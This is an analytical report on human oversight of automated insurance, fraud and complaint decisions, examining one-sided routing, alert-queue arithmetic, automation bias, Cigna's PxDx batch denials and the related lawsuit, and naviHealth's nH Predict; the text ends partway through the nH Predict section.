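# Human oversight of automated decisions in insurance claims, fraud monitoring and customer escalation

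## How claims, fraud and complaint queues work

Insurers, benefit agencies, banks and customer-service departments decide millions of cases a year, such as whether to pay a medical bill, whether to hold a suspicious payment or how to answer a complaint. Many of them use software to sort and summarise these cases and propose an outcome, while a person remains formally responsible for many of the decisions. That person's part in the process is called human oversight, and it varies widely. One reviewer may spend an hour on the medical records and telephone the doctor who wrote them, while another may have two minutes to decide from a paragraph written by software.

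In a full file review, a person reads the underlying records of a case and uses them to decide it. Triage sorts cases, by rule or by score, into those that software closes automatically and those that go to a person. Cases that go to a person wait in a review queue, an ordered list that usually has a target time per case. They often arrive with a recommendation, which is an outcome or score that the software proposes to the person deciding the case.

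### From arrival to decision

In an invented but ordinary claim, a woman with back pain has an MRI scan and the clinic bills her health insurer. Her policy covers the scan only after six weeks of physiotherapy, unless she shows signs of nerve damage. She had two weeks. Under full file review, a nurse first reads the bill, the referral, the physiotherapist's notes and a scanned letter from the family doctor, which says the patient has lost feeling in her left foot, a possible sign of nerve damage. The nurse passes the file to a medical director, a physician whom the insurer or its contractor employs to decide on medical necessity. The medical director reads the letter, calls the family doctor if anything is unclear, and approves the claim. Neither reviewer meets the patient. Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026) points out that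 insurers have no direct access to medical records and rely on summaries that non-clinical staff at the doctor's office often prepare. If the office forgets to attach the letter, even a careful reviewer will not see it.

Under triage, software handles the claim before any person sees it. It reads the procedure and diagnosis codes, extracts the number of weeks of physiotherapy and compares it with the policy. It finds two weeks where the policy requires six, so the claim fails the test for automatic payment and moves to the queue. A second program writes a summary: lower back pain, two weeks of conservative treatment, six-week criterion not met. The reviewer sees this summary beside a recommendation to deny. She has full authority to change the outcome, but the one fact that would make her want to is in the scanned letter. The letter is still in the file, a few clicks away, but nothing on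 the screen gives her a reason to open it.

Many insurers are using or testing tools that summarise or sort documents for staff. *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, by DeFrain, Andrews and colleagues, analyses a survey by US state regulators in which one company described a program that extracts information from scanned clinical documents and displays it to a clinician, who must still review and edit the output. The reinsurer Swiss Re, which handles more than 40,000 corporate claims a year, has used a tool called ClaimsGenAI since mid-2024 to sort documents from the first notice of a loss. PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work*, which relays the company's own account, says the tool found hundreds of chances to recover money from third parties beyond those that claims handlers had already found.

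Unlike insurers with claims, banks never had staff read every payment. An investigator reviewed the full file only after something had raised suspicion, such as a customer's call or a clerk's unease. Suppose a man sends $4,800 to a roofer late at night, from a phone he bought that afternoon. An investigator with the full file sees years of account history and, a week earlier, a payment from the man's home insurer for storm damage. She calls him, asks about the invoice and releases the payment. But she doesn't see frauds that nobody has reported.

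With triage, a model scores every payment before it leaves the bank. A new device, a new payee and an unusual amount push this payment over the threshold, and the system raises an alert, the usual term for a case or transaction that a monitoring system flags as possible fraud or money laundering. The analyst sees the score, perhaps the factors that contributed most to it, and the last few transactions. The insurer's payment is too far back in the history to appear on the screen. He can release the money, hold it or block the account, but a telephone call would take longer than his target time allows. Meanwhile, payments that scored just below the threshold have gone through without anyone looking at them. Still, the bank now has some kind of check on every payment, which it never had before.

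A customer complains that her electricity bill has doubled. In her fourth paragraph she adds that she runs a dialysis machine at home and that the supplier has sent her a disconnection notice. A clerk who reads the whole letter sees that the bill is the smaller problem and calls the department that can stop the disconnection. In a triaged system, a classifier files the letter under "high bill". Simple letters in that category get an automatic answer about tariffs, but this one goes to an agent because the sum is large. The agent receives a one-line summary and a draft reply offering a payment plan. Neither mentions the dialysis machine, because the software reduced the letter to a billing category. Even an agent who reads the whole letter may have no power to stop a disconnection. The outcome then depends on escalation, the passing of a case from software or front-line staff to someone with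 authority to resolve it.

The numb foot and the dialysis machine make these cases exceptions, meaning that their relevant facts fall outside what the rule, model or summary can handle. Exceptions can be easy to decide, and anyone with the letter would settle the dialysis case in a minute. But software cannot use a fact it never took in to flag a case as exceptional, so the case arrives in the queue looking like all the others, with a confident recommendation attached. In the Stanford summary's medical example, tools that assess when a patient can safely leave a rehabilitation hospital rarely have data on whether anyone at home can help.

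### One-sided routing

Many health insurers use software that approves easy cases and sends the rest to a human reviewer, so that only people can deny a request. This is most common in prior authorization, the approval a doctor must get from the insurer before giving certain kinds of care. Aetna's chief technology officer, Nathan Frank, said in TechTarget's *Aetna CTO talks prior auth AI strategy, AI governance* that AI approves around 82% of the company's prior authorization requests in real time. The rest go to a human reviewer, for whom AI gathers the necessary information. An insurer in the regulators' survey likewise said its model was meant to approve a request or send it for normal human review, "and NOT to deny authorizations".

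The industry has publicly committed to this design. AHIP (2025), the trade association of American health insurers, reported that participating plans will issue at least 80% of electronic prior authorization approvals in real time in 2027, provided that the requests include all the clinical documentation. Medical professionals will continue to review every non-approval that is based on clinical reasons. As AJMC (2026) noted, the 80% is a share of approvals, not of all requests.

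The merit of one-sided routing is that no patient should receive an adverse decision (one that goes against the person affected) from a machine alone. But it also changes which requests the reviewer sees. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests and eventually approves 930. That is close to the approval rate of more than 93% that the Stanford summary gives for Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of US public insurance for older people, from 2019 to 2023. If a reviewer reads all 1,000, about 7% of the requests she sees end in denial. If software first approves 820, as at Aetna, she reads only the remaining 180. These include all 70 eventual denials, so about 39% of the requests she sees end in denial. (The two rates come from different populations, so this is only an illustration.) Her sense of a normal request now comes entirely from those the software did not approve. Some were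 held back because the treatment is unnecessary, and others because a form was incomplete or a fact was in a scanned letter, but she can't tell which from their place in the queue.

According to TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*, Wayne DeVeydt, chief financial officer of UnitedHealth Group, told reporters at a second-quarter earnings call that AI does not determine whether care is approved or denied, and Cigna and Aetna have taken the same position. In the same article, Stacie Sutter of Ensemble Health Partners, which manages billing and claims for hospitals and doctors, grants that the insurers' statement is technically true. But she objects that "technology determines which cases enter the denial risk pathway", and also what condition a case is in when it reaches the clinician. She says she is not accusing the reviewing physicians of bias.

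Sutter's employer has interests opposed to the insurers', which is a reason to read her account with caution. Still, her point is compatible with theirs, because a physician can sign every denial while software determines who risks one. DeVeydt's other claim, that AI does not determine approvals, is harder to reconcile with what insurers say elsewhere. Frank describes Aetna's software issuing approvals, and Digital Insurance reported that UnitedHealth aims to process 80% of prior authorizations in real time with AI by the end of 2027. It is hard to see how requests could be approved within seconds unless the AI approves them.

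Doctors cannot tell why software approves one request and sends another to a clinician. Insurers often treat their criteria as proprietary, Sutter said, and the criteria change. A practice can spend more time on documentation in the hope of an automatic approval, or send the standard form and accept a higher chance of delay. Sutter wants insurers to publish approval, denial and overturn rates separately for requests that software routes to clinicians and for those it does not. These rates would help test whether the routing is useful. If medical directors approve most of the requests routed to them, the routing mainly causes delay. If they approve almost none, the software may be very good or the review may be cursory.

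The parties disagree about whether a clinician actually reviews each denial. AHIP says this standard is already in place. KFF Health News' *Deadly Denials* reported, when the insurers made their pledge, that recent lawsuits accuse companies of denying claims within seconds. The best-known example is Cigna's PxDx system, which doctors allegedly used to sign denials in batches.

### The arithmetic of an alert queue

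Fraud monitoring has a different difficulty. Fraud is so rare that even a detector that seems accurate can flag far more honest payments than fraudulent ones. Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments in a day and 0.1% of them, or 1,000, are fraudulent. A detector that catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments would flag 900 fraudulent payments and 9,990 honest ones.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
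|---|---|---|
| Frauds flagged | 90% of 1,000 | 900 |
| Honest payments flagged | 1% of 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Alerts in total | 900 + 9,990 | 10,890 |
| Share of alerts that are fraud | 900 ÷ 10,890 | 8.3% |
| Work at ten minutes per alert | 10,890 × 10 ÷ 60 | 1,815 hours |
| Time that 60 analysts have | 60 × 7 hours | 420 hours |
| Time per alert | 420 × 60 ÷ 10,890 | 2.3 minutes |

A detector's precision is the share of flagged cases that are flagged correctly. Here it is 8.3%, so about eleven alerts in twelve concern honest customers. Precision is low because fraud is rare, and the quality of the model has little to do with it. Honest payments outnumber frauds by 999 to one, so wrongly flagging 1% of them produces far more alerts than catching 90% of the frauds. If 1% of payments were fraudulent, the same detector would have a precision of nearly 48%.

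The bank would need 260 analysts to give each alert ten minutes, but it has 60. If those 60 spend ten minutes on each alert, they clear 2,520 a day and leave 8,370 for the next morning, when another 10,890 arrive. The bank can also raise the detector's threshold. Suppose the stricter setting wrongly flags only 0.2% of honest payments but catches 70% of frauds. The queue then falls to 2,698 alerts, precision rises to 26%, and each analyst has a little over nine minutes per alert, close to the ten needed. But 300 frauds a day now pass without an alert, up from 100, and the review itself will look much better because analysts never see them.

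The alert counts that companies publish for such systems are hard to interpret without the precision, which is the share of alerts that turn out to be real cases. A high count can come from a tool that finds fraud or from one that mostly gives investigators unnecessary work. Swiss Re says ClaimsGenAI produced over 1,000 alerts for possible irregularities in its first year. A thousand alerts would contain 83 real cases at a precision of 8.3% and 500 at a precision of 50%.

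An analyst's accuracy can mislead in the same way. An analyst who closed all 10,890 alerts as innocent without reading them would be right 91.7% of the time but would miss every fraud the detector had caught.

### Automation bias

A person with 2.3 minutes can't check everything, and relying on the machine's output takes the least effort. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. In the MRI case, the reviewer shows it if she reads "six-week criterion not met" and accepts the recommendation without opening the doctor's letter. If she read the letter and still denied the claim, she might be wrong, but the error would be in her own medical judgement. The bias can also lead people not to act, as when a bank clerk has doubts about a transfer but lets it through because no alert has appeared.

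Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, explain why insurance reviewers may rely too heavily on software. When software assembles the evidence and writes the summary, it may give the medical reviewer a preconceived idea of the right answer. Insurance claims staff often lack clinical training and work under extreme time pressure, so they may struggle to spot the software's errors. Another concern is that insurers press reviewers to follow recommendations closely to cut costs. The law requires many plans to have a medical professional review every denial, but Mello and colleagues fear that this safeguard becomes "toothless" under these conditions. Their concerns rest more on reasoning than on measurement, and they acknowledge that concrete evidence on how well the tools work in insurance remains scarce.

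They would require insurers to attest that they use AI only for straightforward approvals, and that a medical professional assesses more complex requests without an AI-curated summary or an AI recommendation to deny. They accept that this would save less time. It would also rule out part of what Aetna describes, where AI gathers information for the human reviewer. How much it would rule out depends on whether the software only fetches documents or also chooses among them.

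At least one insurer has told the regulators that its monitoring can include tools that time decisions, in order to detect possible automation bias among staff who rely on AI. Timing will reveal a reviewer who accepts forty recommendations in ten minutes, but not whether a slower reviewer opened the right document.

### What review was like before

Insurers seldom carried out careful, full file reviews, so it would be unfair to compare these queues with that standard. Jude Odu, who began his career in the appeals and denials department at UnitedHealthcare, described the older process in WLRN's *The 'unintended consequences' of using AI in health insurance coverage decisions*. Nurses and a medical director would discuss a case "for maybe 30 seconds", the medical director would say "Denied", and they would close the file and take up the next.

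This is one man's recollection of one department, and he was not on the committee he describes. He also founded a company that sells AI analysis of health plans. In the same interview he says that a human used to look at all the clinical context before an insurer denied a claim, and that insurers now hand this work almost entirely to AI. The first statement fits badly with his own figure of thirty seconds, and the insurers deny the second. The National Health Law Program's *Voluntary Industry Prior Authorization Commitments*, an advocacy group's attack on the insurers' pledges, gives his account some support. It cites a former Cigna medical director who said that she and other doctors were pressured to rush through reviews without fully examining the records, and that her superiors were "more concerned about being fast than being right".

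According to the Stanford summary of the literature, both older algorithms and human reviewers make frequent errors in processing claims. Appeals give a partial view of how many. Carroll (2025) presented figures to state legislators from the health-policy organisation KFF, showing that patients or doctors appealed 11.7% of prior authorization denials in Medicare Advantage and that insurers reversed 81.7% of the appealed denials. Out of 1,000 denials, about 117 were appealed and about 96, nearly one in ten, were reversed in whole or in part. The 81.7% overturn rate should not be applied to the other 883, because people presumably appeal the denials that look most wrong, and an appeal may bring in documents that the first reviewer never had. The figures are for 2023, when software was already in use, so they don't measure the errors of human reviewers working without it.

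Reviewers also face a large volume of requests. Mike Tuffin, who heads AHIP, said in 2026 that the industry had cut prior authorizations by 11%, or about 6.5 million, according to SmartBrief's *AHIP26*. That implies about 59 million before the cut. Since insurers approve most requests, a person who reads each one spends most of the day confirming clear approvals while patients wait. Delays also do harm. In a KFF survey that Carroll also cites, 26% of patients whose claims an insurer had denied reported significant delays in treatment, and 24% reported a decline in health.

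This is a strong case for automating approvals, and the insurers' critics largely accept it. Mello and colleagues recommend automating clearly allowable requests so that reviewers can concentrate on complex ones. Sutter's company is working with a national insurer to process radiology requests with no person involved on either side. Answers come back within an hour, and she put the success rate at 92%, although the company has not yet extended the method beyond radiology. No public data exist to settle whether AI makes the contested decisions better or worse, and Mello complains that insurers have not shared the information that could prove what they claim.

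### How many insurers use it

The best adoption figures come from a survey that DeFrain and colleagues analysed for the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which American state regulators coordinate. Sixteen states required large health insurers to answer it by January 2025. Of 93 companies, 78 (84%) were using AI or machine learning somewhere in their health insurance operations. Another eight were planning or exploring it, and the regulators' summary, *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), includes them in its figure of 92%.

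Counts by function are more informative about claims than counts of insurers using AI anywhere in the company. Of the 93 insurers, 42 were using AI for fraud detection, 31 for deciding claims and 18 for prior authorization. Another 16 expected to start using it for prior authorization within a year. Some published percentages are calculated differently. Humphreys gives 70% for fraud detection, which matches the count only as a share of the 60 insurers that used or planned to use AI in that area. Mello and colleagues report that 37% of insurers use AI for prior authorization, which matches the counts only if the 16 that expected to start within a year are included.

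The answers from the 76 companies that sell individual policies show one-sided routing clearly. Fifty-two were using, planning or exploring AI to review prior authorizations for approval, and 29 of them had it in live use. Only nine were using, planning or exploring it for denial, and four of them had it in live use. (The survey report does not explain why the 29 in live use for approval differs from the 18 above.) The pattern in fraud work is similar. Twenty-nine of these insurers were using, planning or exploring software that decides non-fraudulent claims by itself, compared with 38 for software that detects suspect claims and refers them.

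The NAIC also asked insurers what share of their algorithms run without human intervention. Fifty-four of the 84 that answered said none did. Fifty-seven reported having at least some algorithms that suggest an answer to a person, who then decides. The companies reported these figures themselves, and the figures cover marketing and pricing as well as claims.

In earlier surveys, 88% of car insurers and 70% of home insurers were using, planning or exploring AI. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC* reported that, among 194 home insurers, 54% named claims as a use for AI and 42% named fraud detection. The surveys are not a sound basis for concluding that health insurers are ahead. Michael Humphreys, the Pennsylvania commissioner who presented the health results, acknowledged in InsuranceNewsNet's *State insurance regulator on pace of AI rules* that the time between the first survey and the latest skews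 the comparison. The health survey also counted as AI some older statistical models that the car and home surveys had left out.

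## Cigna's PxDx: denials signed in batches

Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, has for more than a decade used a system called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") to decide whether to pay for certain routine tests and treatments. Its medical directors sign the denials, but how much they review before signing has been disputed since March 2023, when ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, and The Capitol Forum published an investigation that drew on internal Cigna records and interviews with former employees. Patients sued within months. Cigna calls the article misleading, and no court has yet ruled on what its doctors did.

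### From code to signature

A clinic's bill carries one code for the procedure and another for the diagnosis that prompted it. PxDx checks whether the diagnosis is on Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses for that procedure. If it is, Cigna pays automatically. If it isn't, the software marks the claim for denial, and a medical director signs it electronically in a batch with many others. Each patient then gets a letter stating that the service was "not medically necessary". PxDx only compares codes, whereas naviHealth's nH Predict predicts how long a patient will need care.

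One of these letters went to Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland with persistent pain in his bones. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a blood test in the autumn of 2021, and the test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill.

Former employees told ProPublica that the medical directors signed denials without seeing patient records. "We literally click and submit," said one former Cigna doctor, who said fifty denials took ten seconds. The patients suing Cigna make the same charge in their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024). They list what a doctor could have looked for in the file, such as related injuries, earlier operations, the order of events and any complications. Their figures on the speed of review come from ProPublica, so the complaint doesn't independently confirm them.

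Cigna gave a fuller description in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed with the court. It said that a medical director reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information from the claim, and could approve the denial if he or she agreed with it. This is hard to reconcile with the account of Alan Muney, the former chief medical officer who helped develop PxDx. He told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviews these cases. Even so, Cigna does not claim in its description that its doctors opened medical records. The two sides disagree more about whether the doctors examined the claims at all than about whether they read the medical records.

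### Why the review had to be cheap

Before PxDx, Cigna often paid these claims without reading the file. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary medical denial, which involved a nurse and a medical director, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. The tests and treatments on the PxDx list also typically cost a few hundred dollars, so paying the claim was cheaper.

A 2014 Cigna presentation shows how the list changed this. Cigna was considering adding a test of the autonomic nervous system, which doctors use to look for nerve damage from diabetes and other diseases. At the time, it paid for every such test without review. Officials estimated that adding the test to the list would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save roughly $2.4 million in medical costs, or about $135 per denial. A review costing a few hundred dollars would have cost more than it saved, so the denials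 made financial sense only if the doctor's part cost very little. The officials acknowledged that the change would "create a negative customer experience", but Cigna added the test.

Software could have issued these denials with no doctor involved. Presumably doctors sign them because many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. A former executive who helped conceive the system said he and his colleagues thought it might fall into "a legal gray zone", and that Cigna's legal department approved it.

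### A hundred hours for 300,000 denials

According to Cigna documents that ProPublica reviewed, the company's doctors denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours of work. The table compares this with slower reviews, assuming that a full-time doctor works 320 hours in two months.

| Time per denial | Total for 300,000 denials | Full-time doctors needed |
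|---|---|---|
| 1.2 seconds | 100 hours | 0.3 |
| 12 seconds | 1,000 hours | 3 |
| 1 minute | 5,000 hours | 16 |
| 10 minutes | 50,000 hours | 156 |

The medical director who signed van Terheyden's letter denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. At the average pace, this would have taken her about an hour each working day. One colleague denied more than 80,000 claims and another more than 63,000. If all these figures cover the same two months, the three of them signed most of the 300,000 denials.

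The doctors' individual totals come from scorecards that Cigna sent its medical directors every month. Former Cigna doctors told the reporters that the "PxDx" column on these scorecards counts denials. Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about the numbers at the time. In the scheduling report, it told the court that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that discovery, when the parties must hand over evidence, would show this, but it did not give another figure.

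The average does not show how long anyone looked at a particular claim. A doctor could average 1.2 seconds by studying three claims in a batch of fifty for twenty seconds each and signing the other forty-seven unseen, or by glancing at every claim. Even if the true average were ten times as high, it would be twelve seconds per claim, which is still too short to read a medical file.

Nor can the 300,000 be turned into a denial rate. ProPublica could not establish how many claims PxDx approved over the same period.

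### Cigna's defence

In its formal answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" and calls it a claim review process. Comparing codes with a list is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of a fixed series of steps for a computer to carry out. Cigna's objection would be fair if people took the word to mean AI, since neither side describes PxDx as learning from data. The label does not change what a doctor could see before signing.

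Cigna also told ProPublica that it created PxDx to "accelerate payment of claims for certain routine screenings". In its formal answer, it likewise describes PxDx as a tool for paying for high-volume, low-cost services, but admits using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive, disputes that the purpose was to approve claims. "They were paying all these claims before," he said. "Then they weren't." Howrigon now runs a company that helps doctors in disputes with insurers, but the 2014 presentation supports him on at least one procedure. Cigna was already paying for every nerve test without review, so adding the test to the list could increase denials but could hardly make payment faster. Cigna's explanation may well be right for procedures that nurses and doctors used to check by hand.

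The company also said that its reviews take place after the patient has received the service, and so do not result in "any denials of care". This is true of the test or treatment on the bill, but the patient may still owe the money. Cigna says most of its contracts protect patients from such bills when the doctor is in its network. Treatment also often comes in a series, so a refusal to pay for one session can affect whether the patient continues. Randall Rentsch, one of the plaintiffs, had four spinal injections for a pinched nerve in his neck and alleges that Cigna refused to pay for any of them. By his account, the first two cost $5,014.80, and he carried on only because the pain was severe. Cigna denies sending the first of the letters he describes. A patient with less money might have stopped after one refusal, even though Cigna had not blocked further treatment.

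Cigna's better argument is that the medical judgement takes place when it writes its coverage policies. It says that it bases them on peer-reviewed research, and that each policy states when a test or treatment is medically necessary. If the policy has already settled the question, a doctor who receives a mismatch has little left to decide. Muney told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors, and "that adds administrative expense to medicine".

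In its motion to dismiss the complaint, Cigna (2024) cites ProPublica's article for the statement that PxDx let it cheaply identify claims "that it had a right to deny". The article reports this as the view of Muney, who built the system, not as the reporters' own finding. The statement also assumes that a mismatch of codes shows that Cigna had a right to deny the claim.

### What two codes leave out

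Samantha Dababneh, another plaintiff, also received a PxDx letter calling her vitamin D test not medically necessary. According to the *Third Amended Class Action Complaint*, her doctor wanted to confirm that she had no deficiency, and the complaint mentions no symptoms. Van Terheyden's doctor was looking for the cause of a persistent pain. PxDx marked both tests for denial, but if their plans excluded routine screening, a reviewer who knew these facts might reasonably have paid for his test and refused hers.

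Diagnostic tests are hard to handle with such a list because doctors order them before they have a diagnosis. An accurate bill may carry only a code for a symptom, such as pain or tiredness, and the claim fails if the list accepts only the disease. Claims also fail when a billing clerk enters the wrong code, when the patient has already tried the usual treatment without success, or when the combination is so unusual that nobody thought to list it. Like the numb foot in the MRI claim, these are exceptions that a doctor could often recognise from a page of notes.

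No doctor reviews the claims that Cigna pays by mistake. When the clinic has recorded an accepted diagnosis, the claim matches and Cigna pays it, whether or not the patient has the condition.

More time would not have helped Cigna's medical directors much without more evidence, although the lack of time has attracted most of the attention. Even if Cigna's description of its review is accurate and the 1.2-second figure is wrong, a director who spends five minutes on the procedure code, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy has nearly the same information that the software has already compared. She could notice that the list departs from the policy or that the software has misread a code, but she could not learn about the bone pain unless someone had put it on the claim.

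A review is meaningful when the reviewer has the evidence, time, competence and authority to change the outcome, and sometimes does change it. Cigna's medical directors were qualified doctors and, according to the company, could refuse to approve a denial, but neither side says they had the patient's records. How often they refused also matters, because a reviewer who never departs from the recommendation adds little to it, but ProPublica's figures count only the denials.

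A doctor's signature on a batch could still be useful if the doctor read a sample of the files first. Reading 2% of the 300,000 files for ten minutes each would take 1,000 hours, or about three full-time doctors over the two months. They might well find that the list was rejecting a legitimate use of some test, and Cigna could then correct the list for everyone. Sampling would catch errors that doctors miss when they sign denials unread, though it would not give each patient the individual review that the plaintiffs say Cigna owed them.

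Van Terheyden's appeal shows that a reviewer can err even with the records. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records did not show a "previously documented Vitamin D deficiency", although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. Van Terheyden then took the case to an independent reviewer, who read his medical record and found the test justified. That decision came seven months after the test, and Cigna paid.

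Cigna estimated in one internal document that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, 300,000 denials would lead to 15,000 appeals, and no Cigna doctor would have needed to open the file for the other 285,000. The plaintiffs put the share at roughly 0.2%, but they took this from data that wasn't specific to PxDx and covered insurance plans sold through the public marketplaces in 2021. Cigna told the court that its medical directors can and would reverse a denial on appeal if they received information showing that the service was necessary. This leaves patients to identify wrong denials, and each has to decide whether a bill of a few hundred dollars is worth the trouble of appealing. Nobody outside Cigna knows how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong.

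### *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*

Suzanne Kisting-Leung and other patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. Their third amended complaint had six plaintiffs and three claims. They sought the benefits that Cigna had refused to pay. They also alleged that Cigna had breached its fiduciary duty to act in the interest of plan members under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans, and that it had violated California's unfair competition law.

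On 31 March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California decided which claims could proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). Three of the six plaintiffs, including Kisting-Leung herself, had no PxDx denials. Julie Kessel, a medical officer at Cigna, stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that Cigna had no such letters for these three. They offered no evidence against this, so Drozd held that they could not sue over the use of PxDx.

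Cigna (2024) had explained two of these denials in an earlier motion, saying that Kisting-Leung's plan did not cover a service related to her ultrasound scans and that it had closed Cristina Thornhill's claim because it never received the medical records it had requested. A patient usually can't tell from the refusal alone what kind of review a claim has had, and in this case the lawyers were also mistaken about it.

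Drozd also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits. As Courthouse News reported, they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money, and had relied instead on Cigna's coverage policy or general references to "covered health services". Three plaintiffs, Dababneh, Rentsch and Abdulhussein Abbas, kept their claims for breach of fiduciary duty. Dababneh and Abbas also kept their claims under the California law.

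The fiduciary claim is about the batch signature itself. The plaintiffs say their plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Drozd did not accept that this promise is kept when "a medical director pushes the button", and he called that reading of the plan an abuse of discretion. Because a judge has to take the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true at this stage, he decided only that the conduct they describe could be a breach, and left open whether Cigna's doctors behaved that way. The plaintiffs can win on this point without proving that any particular denial was medically wrong, so the case may end without an estimate of how many were.

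The plaintiffs chose not to amend their complaint again, and the parties moved on to gathering evidence, much of which is shared with *Snyder v. Cigna*, a similar case in Connecticut. The parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, reports that Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The plaintiffs' lawyers had begun questioning Cigna's witnesses in April, and the parties had set aside 13 to 15 October for its remaining corporate representative. The filing lists only Dababneh and Rentsch as plaintiffs.

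On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million members, Hoff (2026) reported in the legal news service Law360. They argued that a class action is the only realistic way to handle the case. The size of the class is not surprising, because at the pace of early 2022 Cigna would deny 1.8 million claims a year through PxDx, though one member can have several denials.

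Cigna had already objected in the scheduling report, arguing that the reasons for a denial differ from service to service and even "from claim to claim", that some members appealed while others did not, and that many never had to pay a bill. The first argument is in some tension with a process that sorted claims by two codes and sent them for signature in bulk. Under the timetable the parties proposed in August, Cigna has until 11 January 2027 to oppose the request and the plaintiffs have until 15 March to reply, so a ruling on the class is unlikely before the spring. The court has set the trial for 30 November 2027.

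## naviHealth's nH Predict: a predicted length of stay and staff targets

After hospital treatment for a stroke or a broken hip, an older person often needs some weeks of post-acute care in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or physiotherapy. If she belongs to a Medicare Advantage plan, her insurer decides whether to pay for the admission and how long to keep paying. UnitedHealthcare, Humana and other insurers pass much of this work to naviHealth, a contractor that a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group bought in May 2020. naviHealth's staff use a program called nH Predict to forecast how many days a patient will stay. Unlike Cigna's PxDx, it does not mark anything for denial. UnitedHealth says that only doctors deny care and that they do not rely on the forecast. Patients who are suing the company allege that it uses the forecast in place of doctors.

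A Medicare Advantage insurer receives a fixed payment for each member, so it saves money when a patient goes home early or never enters a facility. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a staff report from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, used traditional Medicare's 2022 spending to calculate that an average stay in a skilled nursing facility cost about $14,650, compared with about $1,907 for thirty days of home visits.

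### What the program predicts

nH Predict compares a patient with people who have been through a nursing facility before. Casey Ross and Bob Herman, who investigated it for the medical news site STAT in 2023, reported that it uses details such as age, diagnosis and physical function to find similar people in a database of about six million. Its report estimates the length of the stay and how much therapy the patient will receive. It also estimates how far she will recover, what help she will need at home and how likely she is to return to hospital.

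One such report, which the Senate subcommittee obtained, concerns a patient who entered a facility on 3 June 2019. Another insurer presumably covered this patient, since naviHealth began working for UnitedHealthcare only that July. The report projected 16.6 days of care on the basis of "similar patients". According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth issued a denial on the 17th day. This case alone can't show whether the prediction influenced the denial, because an accurate forecast would also produce some matches this close.

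How long similar patients stayed also doesn't establish how long this patient needs to stay. If the forecast is a typical figure for the group, many people in the group stayed longer. Some past stays presumably ended for reasons other than recovery. Medicare patients must pay part of the cost after the 20th day, and UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that this charge may lead some to choose care at home. Medicare's test for coverage, which makes no reference to similar patients, is whether this person needs skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day and whether in practice only a nursing facility can provide it.

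### Who can approve and who can deny

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) and the sworn declarations filed with it give the fullest description of naviHealth's staff. About 460 reviewers handle requests for admission, and about 1,500 care coordinators follow patients who are already in a facility. Both groups are nurses and therapists who may approve care but not deny it. When they can't establish that a patient meets Medicare's criteria, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, who reviews the patient's clinical information and decides. This is one-sided routing, as at Aetna, but with nurses and therapists in place of software.

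The doctors seem to have much more time per case than Cigna's. UnitedHealthcare denied about 74,500 requests for admission to post-acute facilities in 2022, according to the subcommittee's figures. If today's 122 medical directors had issued all those denials, each would have issued about 610, or two or three per working day. Their workload is larger than that because they also review continuing stays, approve some of the cases they receive and work for other insurers.

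Allysia Druga, naviHealth's vice president of clinical operations, says in her declaration that the forecast helps a coordinator prepare for the patient's discharge, for example by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment, and choose when to next check whether the patient still qualifies. On that date the coordinator collects records from the facility and either authorises more days or refers the case to a medical director. Druga adds that coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgement, and that medical directors deny care only by applying Medicare's criteria.

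naviHealth used to run the program for admissions as well. From 2019 until May 2023, a reviewer who referred a request to a medical director also ran an nH Predict report on the patient. These were the very patients whose admission a doctor might refuse. UnitedHealth Group maintains that the medical directors never relied on the reports to deny care. Druga does not say whether they read them, and a doctor who has seen a forecast may find it hard to disregard.

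A January 2022 presentation about naviHealth described a larger role for nH Predict. According to its notes, a coordinator "completes nH Predict to determine optimal" placement while the patient is still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the presentation was wrong if it suggested that the algorithm decided admissions. Nobody has established who wrote the notes or for whom.

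### A target of 1%

The review date can affect when coverage ends, even if no doctor looks at the forecast. Suppose nH Predict predicts a 17-day stay for a woman with a broken hip. By day 24 she can clearly manage at home, but in the week before that, reasonable doctors would disagree about whether she still needs daily therapy. If the coordinator schedules the review for day 17, a medical director could properly end coverage then. If the review is on day 24, the same director could apply the same criteria just as honestly, but the insurer would have paid for another week.

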